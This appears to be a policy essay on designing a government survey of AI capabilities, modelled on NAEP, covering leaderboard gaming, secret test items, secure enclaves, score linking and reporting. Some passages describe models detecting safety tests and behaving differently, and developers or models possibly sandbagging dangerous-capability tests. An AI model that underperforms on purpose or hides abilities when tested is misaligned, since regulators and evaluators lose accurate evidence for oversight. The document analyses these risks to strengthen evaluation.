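A developer can also raise its score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let some developers test versions privately and choose which to make public. In early 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

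The researchers tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in their own tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and said that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, if the site had room. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as more votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated a larger effect, but their figures conflict, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage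 and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it. LMArena is probably right that the advantage on its own site is small and temporary, because thousands of new votes arrive after a model's release. A government test that each model takes once would have no later data to correct the score. If ten equally good versions each answered a separate set of 500 items and got about 60 percent right, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high on average, and with 27 versions about 4.4 points.

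Repeated entries would also let a developer see more of the questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, the share of the site's prompts they received rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Training on such data can raise a model's score. In another of their experiments, a model trained mostly on Arena data won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, while one trained without it won 23.5 percent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. But a government test might also use a fixed set of questions.

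A fairly simple remedy is for each developer to name its entry before the test and for the government to publish every result or none. A developer could still test hundreds of versions on public benchmarks and enter the best scorer, but it could not pick a version because it got lucky on the official test.

Even when a test names the model it scored, customers may get a different one. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not offer it to the public. The standard version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules.

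The obvious answer is to test the product as sold. NIST's AI center has scored released models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek on the same set of tests. Testers could also buy access through an ordinary account, so that the developer would not know who was using the model. They would have to repeat some of the test later, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving every version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. Buyers could then check that they were using the version that was tested.

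Testing only models sold to the public would still let the developer record every question, and anonymous testers could not reach unreleased models or ask for a version without safeguards.

### When a developer wants a low score

The checks described so far would not help much where a developer wants a low score, as it might on questions about biological weapons. A model performing below its ability can fail both old and fresh questions, and a version without safeguards shows its full ability only if the testers use it well.

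Scores depend a great deal on elicitation, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) uses 32 tasks to test whether AI agents can make scientific software run faster. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4 percent when three tasks, which it had apparently refused, were counted as failures, and 65.6 percent on the other 29. If a second model from the same company did those three tasks instead, the score would be 65.2 percent. Leaving out refused tasks raises the score, much as leaving out weak pupils raises NAEP scores.

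The way testers question a model can matter even more. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden marking rules in 14.3 percent of tasks while it was solving them. When the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning and had it list its instructions, it stated such rules in 51.5 percent of a nearly identical set of tasks. Testers who used only the first method would have greatly underestimated what the model knew.

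The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model with a 20 percent chance of completing a task on each try has an 89 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten independent tries. A developer that persuaded the testers to allow only one attempt could stay below a 50 percent threshold without tampering with the model. It could also recommend weak tools or a short time limit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was gaming the test or just limiting costs.

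Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A high score on a dangerous task is therefore much better evidence than a low one. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, while a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it had the wrong tools. The government should therefore do its own elicitation and report how hard it tried, including how many attempts and how much computing each task received. It could also investigate odd patterns, such as a model doing very well in general biology and chemistry but failing every task about making a pathogen. Testers could ask the developer for its own best result on similar tasks, though a company that wanted a low score might not have tried very hard to improve it.

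### Keeping the questions from the developers

Secrecy is the main defence against inflated scores, but a wholly secret test is hard to trust. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes that testers keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Outsiders would know what the test was meant to measure, how the testers had checked that it did so, and how they calculated the scores, but would not see the questions or answers. NAEP already works this way, with public frameworks and secret items, and so does the SAT.

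Truong and colleagues illustrate the danger of publishing test content by comparing old and new programming problems from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten recent ones. They also explain why a secret test needs an independent owner. Scale AI runs private tests of AI models and also supplies developers with training data. That data could resemble its test questions, which would favour its customers even if nobody cheated.

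Economic research suggests that some uncertainty about the scoring can help too. In one model, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting the parts of a job and then picks one at random. Workers who dislike risk respond by putting effort into all the parts. A government could publish a framework with fixed weights for each subject and draw the topics at random each year. A developer that prepared for only a few topics would then risk being tested on others.

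NIST is trying secret tests in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), for which organisations with unpublished data supply the datasets and tasks. According to a July road map (NIST, 2026), the program started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty in its score.

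AITE protects well against leaked questions, but it is not yet much like a survey. Developers can decline to take part, and those that expect to do badly probably will. The tasks come from whoever offers data, not from a framework that defines what the whole test should cover. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others. The public leaderboard would also raise the stakes.

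Testing the most capable models usually puts either the test questions or the model at risk. The testers can send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them, or the developer can send the testers its model, which was very expensive to build and could be stolen.

A pilot in August 2026 avoided this problem for one model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind placed the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The testers' questions went into the same enclave. The hardware produces cryptographic evidence that it is running only software that both sides have approved. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI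 Safety Institute tested it separately with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the model's internal numerical values.

Earlier trials had been less realistic. In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute tried the same software with public questions and an old public model, GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The 2026 pilot used secret questions and a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But that model was small and already well behind the frontier, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. A government might want to use hardware that the developer does not operate. It would also have to show that the method can handle long tasks in which a model uses the internet and other software, since every outside connection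 is a possible leak.

Even a perfectly secure enclave keeps only the exact questions secret. A developer can still read the public framework and train on thousands of similar tasks, which is allowed and may make the model more useful. The government can respond by changing the form of the questions from year to year, which Texas failed to do with its school test.

Without an enclave, the government should assume that a developer has seen every item sent to it. Truong and colleagues point out that people forget most of a test, whereas a company's computers can store all of it. NAEP can therefore use an item for years, but an AI survey should normally use each item only once. A pool of 2,000 items would last four years at 500 a year. If the government also tested each big release, using 500 new items every three months, the pool would last one year. An enclave would let the government reuse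 many of those items, which is perhaps its greatest practical advantage.

### Lessons from face recognition and bank stress tests

NIST has for many years used a sequestered test (one whose items stay with the tester) to evaluate face recognition. Any developer can send in software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it never gives to developers. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a test is over, but that it publishes its methods and detailed results.

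NIST also limits each developer to about one algorithm every four months, or about three a year. On a test of 500 items, the best score among three equally good entries would be about 1.9 points too high on average, less than half the error with 27 entries. The limit also makes it harder for a developer to learn about the hidden photographs by making small changes to its algorithm and watching the score.

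An AI survey could copy the entry limit directly, but the rest would be harder to copy. A face recognition program is small enough to run on NIST's computers, and its maker loses little by handing over a copy that NIST can run but not easily take apart. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, and a stolen copy could be worth billions of dollars. Face recognition also has clear right answers, so NIST can score millions of comparisons automatically. Much of the work an AI survey should cover needs human markers, who have to see the questions and might reveal them.

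The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests are a closer comparison for AI developers. Each year the Fed estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. About 20 to 35 banks take part in a given year, and all of them can afford experts who study the test full time. The Fed publishes the details of the recession and requires the banks to supply data on their loans and investments. It then runs the data through its own models, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

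For years the Fed described these models only in general terms, partly to prevent gaming. Suppose the Fed's model predicted that a certain kind of property loan would lose 2 percent of its value in a recession, when the true loss would be 6 percent. A bank that knew this could move $10 billion into such loans. The test would show a loss of $200 million on them instead of $600 million, and the bank would need less capital although it had taken on more risk. If many banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

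The banks objected that the secret models made their capital requirements unpredictable and left them no way to challenge errors. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should have let the public comment on the models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments before making major changes to them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the plan and warned that it would make the test easier to game.

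Both sides had a point. A bank that must raise billions of dollars because of a calculation has a strong claim to see how the calculation works. An AI developer could say the same if a secret test kept its model off the market, and a court might agree. Secrecy is easier to defend in a survey that carries no penalties, because a developer that cannot lose a licence or a contract over its score has much less right to see the questions. The low stakes also give developers less reason to cheat.

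The test for dangerous capabilities would have no such protection, because it would inform decisions about individual models. The government could let an independent panel with security clearance examine any items that a developer disputed, and correct the score if the panel found a mistake. The developer would get a fair hearing without seeing the questions, though it would have to trust the panel.

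## Tracking change and reporting results

NAEP measures change mainly by reusing questions. An AI survey that replaced its questions every year, to stop developers from preparing for them, would need another method. It could give the old and new questions to the same stored models, which, unlike pupils, do not change. This would measure overall progress well enough, since AI improves so fast, but it would often fail to show whether progress was speeding up.

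### How NAEP keeps its trend lines

When NAEP changes the test, for example by moving from paper to computers, it runs a bridge study to measure how much the change affects scores. In the simplest kind, two randomly chosen groups of pupils take the old and new versions in the same year. Suppose pupils average 240 points on paper and 237 on computers. Apart from chance, the groups are equally able, so analysts can estimate that the computer version is about 3 points harder and adjust later results for the difference. If each average has a standard error of 1.1 points, the 3-point estimate has a standard error of 1.6, and that uncertainty affects every later comparison across the change.

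Stable frameworks, reused questions and bridge studies have kept some of NAEP's trend lines going for 30 years, according to the National Academies. NAEP ended others and started new ones for twelfth-grade mathematics in 2005, science in 2009 and writing in 2011, because the new frameworks measured something too different from the old ones.

The long-term trend test avoids most of these problems because it has hardly changed, apart from an update in 2004 that replaced outdated material. But some of its questions therefore cover what schools expected pupils to know 50 years ago. NAEP updates its other test to keep up with what schools teach.

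### The 1986 reading anomaly

In 1986, NAEP reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds, which showed how sensitive a trend can be. The drop was apparently the first abnormal result in the survey's 18-year history and delayed the reading report by at least four months, according to Rothman (1988) in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that scores for 13-year-olds had risen slightly. Children learn to read over many years, so it was hard to see how the oldest and youngest groups could have become so much worse in two years while the middle group improved.

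The test had changed in several ways since 1984. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of each age group, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. Pupils also saw the old reading questions next to different material.

A panel of experts blamed the declines on the changes in the test's design and administration, which it thought might have hurt weaker pupils most. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real. No one could tell from the 1986 data who was right, because both the pupils and the test had changed.

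So in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to similar groups of pupils. If one group did worse, its version had to be responsible. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers concluded that reading ability had slipped only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. The change of context probably explained most of the drop, but the researchers did not fully understand it, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its published trend.

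The report's rule was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two assessments in a row. According to NAEP's *Context Effects*, changes in the surrounding questions or in time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when testers measure small changes, though the changes in AI are large.

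### Why an AI test cannot stay the same

The Texas fourth-graders' four-year gain in NAEP reading would raise the share of correct answers on a typical question from 60 percent to only about 65 percent. NAEP can therefore use a question for many years before it becomes too easy.

AI tasks stop being useful much faster. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, two models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in the institute's main cyber test, which take a human expert at least eight hours. The test had only six tasks that long, so it could no longer measure how good those models were.

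Testing conditions also change. AISI followed the 1986 rule by allowing every model the same 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) for each task. This kept the results comparable, but it lowered the newest models' results because long tasks need more tokens and newer models make better use of extra ones. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, one recent model's "time horizon", the length of task it could complete 80 percent of the time, rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

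The token limit affected the trend as well as the scores. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A time horizon that doubles every five months would grow about fivefold in a year. With a trend 60 percent steeper, the time horizon would double every 3.1 months and grow about fourteenfold in a year.

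Changes to the test caused most of the drop in NAEP scores in 1986. With AI, keeping the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens hid real growth in capabilities, because hackers and businesses can use more than that on a task that matters to them. A government could copy NAEP's two tests by running each model once with a fixed, modest budget, for comparison with earlier years, and again with a large budget and the best tools available. When it changed the fixed budget, it could run several old and new models under both the old and new budgets, as in a bridge study. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets.

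### Linking tests through models that took both

A survey also has to compare models that answered different questions. Linking makes this possible by putting different tests on one scale, through either shared questions or a shared test taker. Suppose an old model takes both the 2025 test and the harder 2026 test. It gets 70 percent right on the 2025 test (odds of 7 to 3) and 40 percent on the 2026 test (odds of 2 to 3), so its odds are 3.5 times better on the 2025 test. A new model takes only the 2026 test and gets 65 percent. If the two tests separate strong and weak models equally well, the new model's odds would also be 3.5 times better on the 2025 test, which means it would have scored about 87 percent.

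The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does the same with many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to connect them. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks.

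The index uses the same formula as NAEP's two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (the counterpart of an item's discrimination) together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent (after adjusting for guessing and similar effects), because capability is hard to estimate from scores near 0 or 100 percent. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

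These are some of the models that had the highest score when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

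Since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The newer trend line reached 166 in late September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166, so progress appears to have continued at about the same pace.

This rate shows how long a benchmark stays useful. On ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. At 14 points a year, frontier models gain that many in 11 months, and they take two years to go from 5 to 95 percent. On WeirdML, with a slope of only 0.08, going from 5 to 95 percent would take about five years. A government should therefore mix easy and very hard tasks, which makes the slope shallower and keeps the test useful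 for longer.

The index is a reasonable summary of progress. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted time horizons in software work better than most single benchmarks did. But it has the weaknesses of its sources, including scores that developers have chosen to publish, and it reduces each model to one number. A model's score on the index can also change later. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both were about a point and a half higher, which is five or six weeks of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so new results for some models can change the scores of others.

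A change in the rate of progress is harder to detect. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method falsely indicated an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. A government that announced an acceleration on that evidence alone would often be wrong.

Official testers would have a big advantage over Epoch, which depends largely on whichever results exist, because they could choose which models to run on which tests and ensure enough overlap. Without that overlap, scores can be hard to compare. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's internal version of the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, but has too few results in common with the public index for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly.

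### How linking errors add up

Each link between one test and the next has some error, and the errors accumulate over a chain of tests. If each link has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, a comparison across n links has a standard error of √n points, because the variances add. A survey that tests every quarter and links each test to the previous one has 16 links after four years, so a comparison of its first and last tests has a standard error of 4 points. A survey that tests every two years, as NAEP does in reading and mathematics, has two links over the same period and a standard error of about 1.4 points.

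A 4-point error would obscure a trend in pupils' reading scores, which may not change that much in a decade. It matters less for AI. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by 56 points in four years, and the survey's estimate would range from about 48 to 64. But if the frontier gained 28 points in the first two years and 34 in the next two, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 4, so officials could not be confident that progress had sped up.

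Errors in the same direction are worse because they add up instead of partly canceling out. If developers had seen some of the linking questions, and this made each quarter's gain look half a point too large, the total gain would look 8 points too large after 16 links, compared with 1 point after two.

NAEP's long-term trend test keeps the chain of links between tests short by reusing old questions. An AI survey could not link every test directly to the first one, because the best models would soon get almost every question on it right. But it could link all of a year's quarterly tests to one base test and replace the base test each year. A four-year comparison would then involve four yearly links and at most one quarterly link, for a standard error of about 2.2 points.

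### Keeping old models as fixed reference points

Testers can run a 2024 model on a 2026 test, but NAEP can't give new questions to fourth-graders as they were two years earlier. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two simulated networks, with several computing budgets. If an unchanged model does worse on a new test than on an old one, the new test is harder for it.

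This also resolves much of the conflict between secrecy and measuring change. The government could run old open-weight models on its own computers, where no developer would see the questions, and use them to link each year's questions to the next year's. It would need more than one model, because a new test could be unusually easy or hard for any single model. If that difference were typically 4 points, averaging across 16 independent models would give a link with a standard error of one point. In practice it would take more than 16, because models with similar training are not independent.

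Open-weight models would help less with the hardest tasks because they trail the best closed models. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, its old scores remain, but no one can find out how it would have done on new tasks, with better tools or with a larger budget. If the models in AISI's comparison had been withdrawn after testers ran them with 2.5 million tokens, AISI could not have discovered how much that limit distorted the trend.

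A government could ask each developer to keep the exact version of every model tested available to official testers for, say, five years. The exact version matters because capabilities can differ between versions of the same model. When AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. Testers should also store the scaffold and any web pages that the tasks use, since an old model with new tools is no longer a fixed reference point.

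### Testing by the calendar or by release

NAEP's schedule would be much too slow for AI. A survey that tested models at the start of September 2024 and again two years later would have found a rise of about 32 points on Epoch's index. It would have missed 12 of the 13 record-setting models in between, which appeared about every 53 days, and could not have shown when progress sped up. NAEP's Governing Board is also trying to make the assessment faster. Its *Next Gen NAEP* describes a project begun in 2026 that will look at using AI to speed up development and reporting while protecting its trend line.

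Testing every release, however, would use too many questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google had released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. If each model took 500 new questions, testing Google's models alone would use up a pool of 2,000 in that time.

Fixed test dates make costs predictable and give a developer no extra attempts for releasing more often. But a model released the day after a quarterly test would not be tested for three months, during which the frontier moves by about 3.5 points on the ECI. A developer could also time a release to miss the test, so the government might announce the quarter but not the day.

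The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. In 2024 it listed several reasons to test a model, including signs that it had beaten the previous best, a major update after release, and outside research that might bring out new abilities. This approach makes sense for finding dangers early, but it produces uneven trend data, with many results in busy months and few in quiet ones.

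The best compromise is probably a quarterly test for the trend, with a short check of every major release in between. Testers would give the full test early only to a model that seemed to set a record, and they would mark that result as provisional until the next regular round. The published trend should plot each score at the model's release date and list the test date beside it, so that testing delays don't make progress look slower than it was.

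### What Basic, Proficient and Advanced would mean for a model

NAEP's 500-point scale means little to most parents, so NAEP also reports how many pupils reach each of three achievement levels. Basic means partial mastery of the knowledge and skills a pupil needs, Proficient means solid performance on challenging material, and Advanced means superior performance. In fourth-grade reading, the levels begin at 208, 238 and 268 points.

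The Governing Board sets these thresholds with help from panels of teachers, other educators and members of the public. In the original method, each panelist imagined a pupil who was only just Proficient and estimated that pupil's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates averaged 65 percent over 40 questions, such a pupil should get 26 right, and analysts could convert that to a scale score. The panelists saw one another's estimates and revised their own over several rounds before the board made the final decision.

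In 1999 a National Research Council committee called this process fundamentally flawed. It thought the task was too difficult and confusing for judges, found their judgments inconsistent across question types, and considered some of the results unreasonable. A 2017 National Academies review criticized the procedure less but wanted better evidence of what the levels mean and how people use them. The levels' names can also mislead readers, because Proficient is a higher standard than working at grade level. In 2024, 31 percent of fourth-graders were at least Proficient in reading and 60 percent were at least Basic, so the first figure does not mean that the other 69 percent cannot read properly.

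A "Proficient" model would be even harder to define. Schools have some idea of what a fourth-grader should know, but there is no equivalent for a model. Judges would also struggle to imagine a barely Proficient model, because models can solve difficult mathematics problems and still fail at counting coffee mugs. With six developers, reporting the percentage of Proficient models would be of little use, since a rise from 50 to 67 percent would mean that only one more model had reached the standard.

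An older NAEP system is a better guide. It divided reading scores into five levels, from rudimentary to advanced (Education Week, 1985). The levels described what pupils at certain points on the scale could do, without setting what they should be able to do. A government could describe models in the same way. AISI, for instance, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in its test and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each. This description is clumsier than "Proficient", but it specifies the kind of task, the success rate and the conditions.

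Even these descriptions will need replacing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that many comparisons with human performance stop being useful as models become very good. If a model completes every task an expert could do in a day, testers will have to find longer tasks or measure something else, such as cost or the rate of serious mistakes.

### Trends without names, leaderboards and secret results

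A government also has to decide whether to name the models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the main official example of a report without names. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model, and many of the report's charts show only the best result so far. The report mentions OpenAI and Anthropic when describing types of safeguard, but does not label any result with a model or company.

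These are some of the main results:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat a model's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

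AISI reported that models had gone from scoring worse than experts with PhDs on biology questions to scoring as much as 60 percent higher. The experts averaged 38 percent, so the best models got about 61 percent. AISI also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The table's last row compares only two models, so it does not show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger.

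A legislator can learn a lot from this without knowing which company made which model, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had revised this estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. When AISI published the revision in May, it named both models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so other researchers could compare its results with their own. Omitting names also protects companies less than it seems to, because release dates can identify a model when there are so few developers.

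The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would publish regular editions, but its list of posts showed no second edition by late November 2026. It has instead published many separate results that name models. In one evaluation, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. A company deciding how soon to strengthen its defences can use that comparison, which would be much harder to verify without the model names.

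Leaderboards that name models, such as Epoch's and the one NIST plans for AITE, are the most useful to customers, but they encourage people to care about tiny differences. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In Epoch's September data, the lead was 0.8 points, and each model's 90 percent interval was about 6 points wide. A government leaderboard should show such models as tied, though newspapers might still rank them.

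Classified results, which the American government already relies on heavily, can cover unreleased models and dangerous tasks in detail. But fewer people see them, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. NAEP's staff, an outside panel and a dissenting professor all examined the drop in the 1986 reading scores, and it still took a second round of testing to explain most of it. A secret survey that made a similar mistake might mislead officials for years.

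For general capabilities, the government could first publish a trend without names, then add the names, intervals and testing conditions about six months later. The delay would make the scores less useful in advertising, but researchers could still check them. For dangerous capabilities, the government could publish only the trend without names, as AISI did.

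## Comparing states and countries

NAEP's best-known results compare the states, but a table of AI capabilities by state would show nearly the same figure for each one, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Comparing countries would be more useful because they have different developers. But few countries build frontier models, so most governments could supply testers but would have no domestic models to test.

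### How NAEP came to compare states

The people who planned NAEP in the 1960s wanted state results. According to Vinovskis (1998), *The Creation and Evolution of the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB)*, Francis Keppel, the US Commissioner of Education, expected competition to push states to reform their schools. Educators feared unfair comparisons and federal control of the curriculum, and the school administrators' association told its members to stay out of even the pilot tests. In February 1966 Ralph Tyler, the psychologist who led the planning, promised the administrators that NAEP would report on nothing smaller than four large regions. This calmed many critics but made the results much less useful to state and local officials.

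In January 1987 a study group led by Lamar Alexander, the governor of Tennessee, and H. Thomas James, a former foundation president, called NAEP's lack of state results a serious weakness. The group compared NAEP to a weather map that gave the temperature only for the whole country and a few big regions. It expected its proposed changes to raise NAEP's annual cost from about $4 million to $26 million, with about $13.5 million of the increase for state data.

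A committee of the National Academy of Education replied that rankings mostly show which states have richer schools and fewer struggling pupils, and that a state learns more from tracking its own progress. Daniel Koretz of RAND objected that NAEP could not explain the differences it found between states. For example, a state with poor mathematics teaching in its middle schools might still beat its neighbour in eighth grade because its elementary schools were good.

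Congress compromised in 1988 by authorising a trial of state testing. States could volunteer for eighth-grade mathematics in 1990, and for fourth-grade reading and fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics in 1992. Outside experts judged whether the results were valid. They recommended more trials, and after another in 1994 they advised Congress to make state testing permanent. In March 1997 the board announced a schedule of state tests up to 2010, and almost nobody protested. No Child Left Behind then made participation a condition of federal money.

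On 15 May 2026 the board approved additional state results for twelfth-grade reading and mathematics and eighth-grade civics from 2028, eighth-grade science in 2029 and twelfth-grade civics in 2032, according to AERA's *Nation's Report Card to Add New State-Level Assessments Under Expanded Schedule* (2026). States can choose whether to take part and will pay nothing. The 74's *A year ago, experts worried about NAEP's future* reports that the vote was 16 to 3 and that each new result will need a sample of 1,200 to 2,000 pupils. One member who voted against the plan doubted that enough states would sign up for the twelfth-grade tests. An education consultant thought those results would add little unless seniors tried harder. That worry is reasonable given how seniors responded to small payments in the experiment by Braun and colleagues.

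### What the comparison is for

States write their own tests and choose their own pass marks. McGrath (2026) points out in *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading* that some states now report that 65 or 70 percent of their pupils are proficient and others only 30 percent, partly because their pass marks are so different. NAEP gives the same test everywhere, so it can show where each state's pass mark lies.

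NCES calls this method mapping. Analysts find the percentage of pupils in the NAEP-sampled schools who passed the state's test, then find the NAEP score that the same percentage of pupils in those schools reached. That score is the state's threshold on the NAEP scale.

Maine gives a rough idea of how far apart the standards can be. In 2024, only 26 percent of its fourth-graders were Proficient in reading on NAEP, while the state said about two-thirds of pupils across seven grades were proficient by its own standard, according to *Maine 4th graders math and reading skills are among the lowest* (2025). If two-thirds of the fourth-graders also met the state standard, and NAEP scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 points, Maine's threshold would be about 200 on the NAEP scale, a little below Basic. A hypothetical second state with the same NAEP scores, but where only 30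 percent of pupils met the state standard, would have a threshold of about 234, just short of Proficient.

A common test also reveals when a state moves its threshold. Oklahoma reported that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading rose 24 points between 2022 and 2024. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* explains that the state had lowered its standards and did not mention this when it released the scores. By the old standards, the 2024 results would have been no better than those of 2023.

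The latest full federal study, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026), came out in February 2026 and uses results from 2022. For 2024, NCES has so far published only a preliminary version that sorts the states into broad bands. NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* (2026) warns readers not to conclude that NAEP's levels are more valid than the states' own. Mapping shows only that a state's threshold is low, and a low threshold may suit a state that wants to find children who need help.

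Mapping depends on everyone taking the common test. According to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), mapping state standards is possible because Congress required the states to participate in NAEP.

### What could differ between states in AI

NAEP's state averages differ because the states have different pupils. A frontier model gives answers of the same quality in Ohio and Oregon, apart from random variation. The government could instead credit each model to the state where its developer is based, but then California would have most of the scores and the great majority of states would have none.

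AI use does vary between states, and it is easy to sample because every state has thousands of businesses. If 25 percent of a random sample of 1,200 firms use AI, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, whether the state is California or Wyoming. But the comparison would have the same problem as the school rankings. Suppose 60 percent of computing firms and 20 percent of all other firms use AI in every state. The overall rate would be 24 percent in a state where computing firms are 10 percent of the total and about 21 percent in a state where they are 2 percent, even though similar firms in the two states use AI at the same rate. Analysts would need to compare states industry by industry.

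Surveys of AI use would also miss some of it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Downloading a model leaves no record of a sale, and a firm that buys software may not know which model is inside it. A survey would still help officials who plan training or worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, though it would measure adoption rather than capability.

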